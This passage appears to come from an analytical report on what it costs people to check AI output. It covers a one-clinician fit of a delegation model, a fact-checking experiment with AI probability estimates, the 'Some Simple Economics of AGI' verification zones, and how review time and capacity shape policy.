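| Time, clinician alone | 172.5 seconds | Recorded |
| Time, clinician with AI | 116.8 seconds | Recorded time minus an assumed allowance |
| Chance of catching an AI error, φ | 0.093 | Calculated from the success rates |
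| Checking skill, α | 0.108 | Calculated from φ and the times |

The chance of catching an error comes from rearranging the success formula with every case delegated:

> φ = (15/38 − 14/38) ÷ (24/38 × 17/38) = 0.093

The numerator is the improvement over the AI alone. The denominator is the improvement if the clinician had noticed every AI error. It is based on the AI's 24 failures and the clinician's success rate of 17 in 38.

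To calculate α, the researchers subtracted about 10 seconds for redoing cases, which left 106.7 seconds of checking. That was 90% of the longest checking time in their data, so they set s at 0.903. Solving 1 − e^(−0.903α) = 0.093 gives an α of 0.108. At that rate, finding an existing error would take about 18 minutes on average, compared with the 5 minutes that Lijo assumed.

The estimate depends entirely on a single case, the difference between 15 successes and 14. The next table shows the same calculation for other results, with everything else unchanged.

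| Successes with AI, out of 38 | Chance of catching an error | α |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 16 | 0.186 | 0.25 |
| 17 | 0.279 | 0.45 |

One more success would have more than doubled α, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. Huang and colleagues calculate that the clinician could reach a hypothetical quality standard by raising α to 0.335. This would roughly triple the measure of skill, but it corresponds to fewer than two more successes.

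The time of 116.8 seconds is also uncertain, because the researchers calculated it rather than measuring it. The clinician took longer with AI than without. The researchers assumed that part of the recorded time with AI went on entering answers, so they subtracted 172.5 seconds, the time without AI, multiplied by the share of cases in which the clinician's answers matched the AI's. This turned a slowdown into an apparent saving of 56 seconds. The subtraction is hard to justify, because the clinician also had to enter answers without AI, and the researchers deducted nothing for that from the 172.5 seconds.

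They also excluded the 4.9% of cases that the AI got right and the clinician got wrong, because in their model a reviewer never overrules a correct answer. If two of those cases were this clinician's, including them would give the AI 16 successes and the clinician with AI 15, which would make the estimated chance of catching an error negative. The strict definition of success, by contrast, lowers the estimate, because a clinician who corrects only one of the AI's two wrong labels gets no credit.

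The fit puts this clinician in the manual-work group, which is plausible for someone who got 17 cases right alone and 15 with AI. But the calculation also requires a value for getting a case right, which the researchers inferred by assuming that the clinician had already chosen the best possible amount of checking. The inferred value was 4,646 seconds, or about 77 minutes, of the clinician's time.

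Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and do not claim that it validates the model. One clinician's averages give only one point on the curve relating effort to errors caught, and many curves pass through that point. Testing the curve's shape would require the same people to check similar AI output for different lengths of time.

### Fact-checking as a guide to moderation

Two of the researchers behind the chest X-ray study also ran a fact-checking experiment that comes closer to content moderation. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) recruited 1,501 American adults, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, of the probability that each statement was true. They earned 35 cents per correct answer, and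 greater accuracy improved their chance of winning $20.

Participants took an average of 46.8 seconds per statement and got 73.5% right. They would have got 73.3% right by copying the AI, but people and the AI did well on different statements.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of copying the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
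| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The researchers needed only the third column to design a policy. They did not have to model how people think or how hard they try, because both already affect the measured accuracy. This assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, not to the rule the designer used to produce it. The best policy lets the AI decide when its estimate is below 33% or above 69% and gives the remaining statements to people.

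| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases; people see its estimate for the rest | 75.1% |
| AI decides the confident cases; people judge the rest without its estimates | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |

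A second experiment tested all of these policies except full automation, and every result was within 1.6 percentage points of the model's prediction. This is much stronger evidence for the model than a close fit to the data used to build it.

For moderation, the results suggest that showing people the AI's estimate is most useful when they have to make every decision. It adds about six percentage points in that case, but only 0.3 points when the AI decides the confident cases itself and people see its estimate on the rest. A platform that keeps people in charge of every decision could use a simple red, yellow and green rating, which works almost as well as an exact probability.

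People took about 40% less time to review a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Automating the cases where the AI is confident would therefore remove many of the ones people review fastest.

Agarwal and colleagues maximised accuracy without counting the cost of people's time. At $18 an hour, Facebook's 2020 minimum for American contract moderators, the average judgement of 46.8 seconds costs about 23 cents. When the AI's estimate is 50%, a person raises accuracy by 12 percentage points, so paying for the judgement is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $1.95. At an estimate of 57%, the gain is 7 points and the threshold is about $3.30. The true thresholds are somewhat higher because uncertain statements take longer than average. A platform that counted this cost would send fewer items to people than the published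 policy does.

The fact-checkers also gave their own judgement too much weight. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. They gave the AI's estimates about the right weight, whereas the radiologists had given the AI too little. Training that builds trust in AI might therefore help radiologists, but it would not address overconfidence, the fact-checkers' main problem.

Moderation differs from this task in several ways. Moderators apply a company's rules, which can be ambiguous, whereas facts from Wikipedia usually are not. Participants saw the correct answer after every statement, but moderators rarely find out whether they were right. The experiment also weighted both kinds of error equally, although leaving up a credible threat can do far more harm than removing a joke.

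The researchers also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than with GPT-4o. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything, and including the cost of people's time could easily eliminate that advantage.

### Models that assume a cost of checking

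*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a whole economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially while the cost of verifying the result is limited by human time. As the gap between them widens, AI can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. The paper sorts work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
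| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The main concern is the Runaway Risk Zone, where companies have an incentive to use AI output without checking it. The incentive is strongest when other people bear part of the damage. Suppose a review costs $1.30, the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors. If an error does $1,000 of damage, each review prevents an average of $7 in losses. But if the company bears only $100 of that damage, the review saves it an average of 70 cents, so it skips the review even though it would prevent losses to society of more than five times its cost. Competition strengthens the incentive, because a company that pays for review has higher costs than one that does not.

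The paper also argues that the supply of reviewers will shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer experts later. Experts also help to replace themselves when companies turn their knowledge into training data. If this is right, the hourly cost of skilled review should rise over time. The measurements in radiology and code review cannot test this prediction because they come from people who learned their jobs largely before AI did much of the work.

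The measurements only partly support the idea that human time sets a minimum cost for verification. A person still needs seconds or minutes to examine an item, and the cost per error caught rises as AI errors become rarer. But the cost per item can fall substantially when one decision covers many copies of a post, and AI can help people read normal X-rays faster. A single verification cost for the whole economy would hide these differences.

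Assumed values can be far from measured ones, even in a model of a single task. In the illustration by Huang and colleagues, doing the task by hand costs up to five times as much as the most thorough check. In their fit, an unaided reading took 172.5 seconds and checking took 106.7, a ratio of only 1.6, even after the generous allowance for entering answers.

### Constant, rising or limited by capacity

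A constant cost per item suits an organisation that buys reviews at a fixed price. Agarwal and colleagues paid by the case, so their cost stayed at $10 whether a reading took one minute or five. An organisation that pays reviewers by the hour can safely assume a constant cost only if the mix of cases does not change.

Once AI takes the easy cases, a rising review time per case fits the evidence better than a constant one. In Germany's PRAIM study, mammograms took an average of 50 seconds to read overall, but those that the AI had not tagged as normal took 67 seconds. A delegation model that used the overall average would underestimate the reading time for these remaining cases by a quarter. Making the modeled reading time depend on the AI's prediction corrects this. The data are often available because the software that produces the prediction can also log the reading time.

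The cost of finding each additional error can also rise within one item, as each extra minute of checking finds less. The evidence for this is much weaker. The 2015 CT pilot compared only two reading speeds, too few to establish a curve, and the radiologists were reading scans themselves rather than checking an AI's answers.

The main limit on code review may be reviewers' available hours. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as the number of pull requests grew. A constant price per review cannot explain that drop by itself, because at a constant price the company could buy as many reviews as it wanted.

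Huang and colleagues also fit a version of their model that limits the clinician's time. Their fitted clinician takes 172.5 seconds to read a case unaided, so could not read every case that way under an average limit of 120 seconds per case. The best policy in the model is to hand about 30% of cases to the AI without checking its work and read the rest unaided. Checking the AI's work would take too long for the few errors it would catch. The underlying numbers are too unreliable to guide a hospital's decisions, but the example shows how a shortage of time can lead to unchecked work even when the worker is more accurate than the AI.

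Several parameters have little or no data behind them:

| Parameter | How the studies handle it | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an uncaught error | Varied across a wide range, or inferred from an assumption about the clinician | Following missed errors to their consequences |
| Employer's stake in success and in the worker's effort | Assumed | Claims, refunds, repair costs and payroll records |
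| Errors caught for each extra minute of checking | One point per clinician on an assumed curve | Checking the same AI errors under several time limits |
| Correct AI answers that reviewers overturn | Included in measured accuracy for X-rays and fact-checking; excluded from the one-clinician fit | Recording the AI's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer for every item |
| Accuracy after AI removes the easy cases | Tested in fact-checking; assumed for X-rays | Randomly assigning reviewers to full or filtered queues |

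None of the three fitted studies covers code review. Google's data give an estimate of 39 minutes per review, and participants in a small experiment caught 39% of the silent bugs in AI-written code. But the two numbers come from different people doing different tasks, so a model using both would combine a review time and a catch rate that may never occur together. A company could measure both by planting bugs in AI-written changes and logging how long its own programmers take to review them and how many of the bugs they catch.
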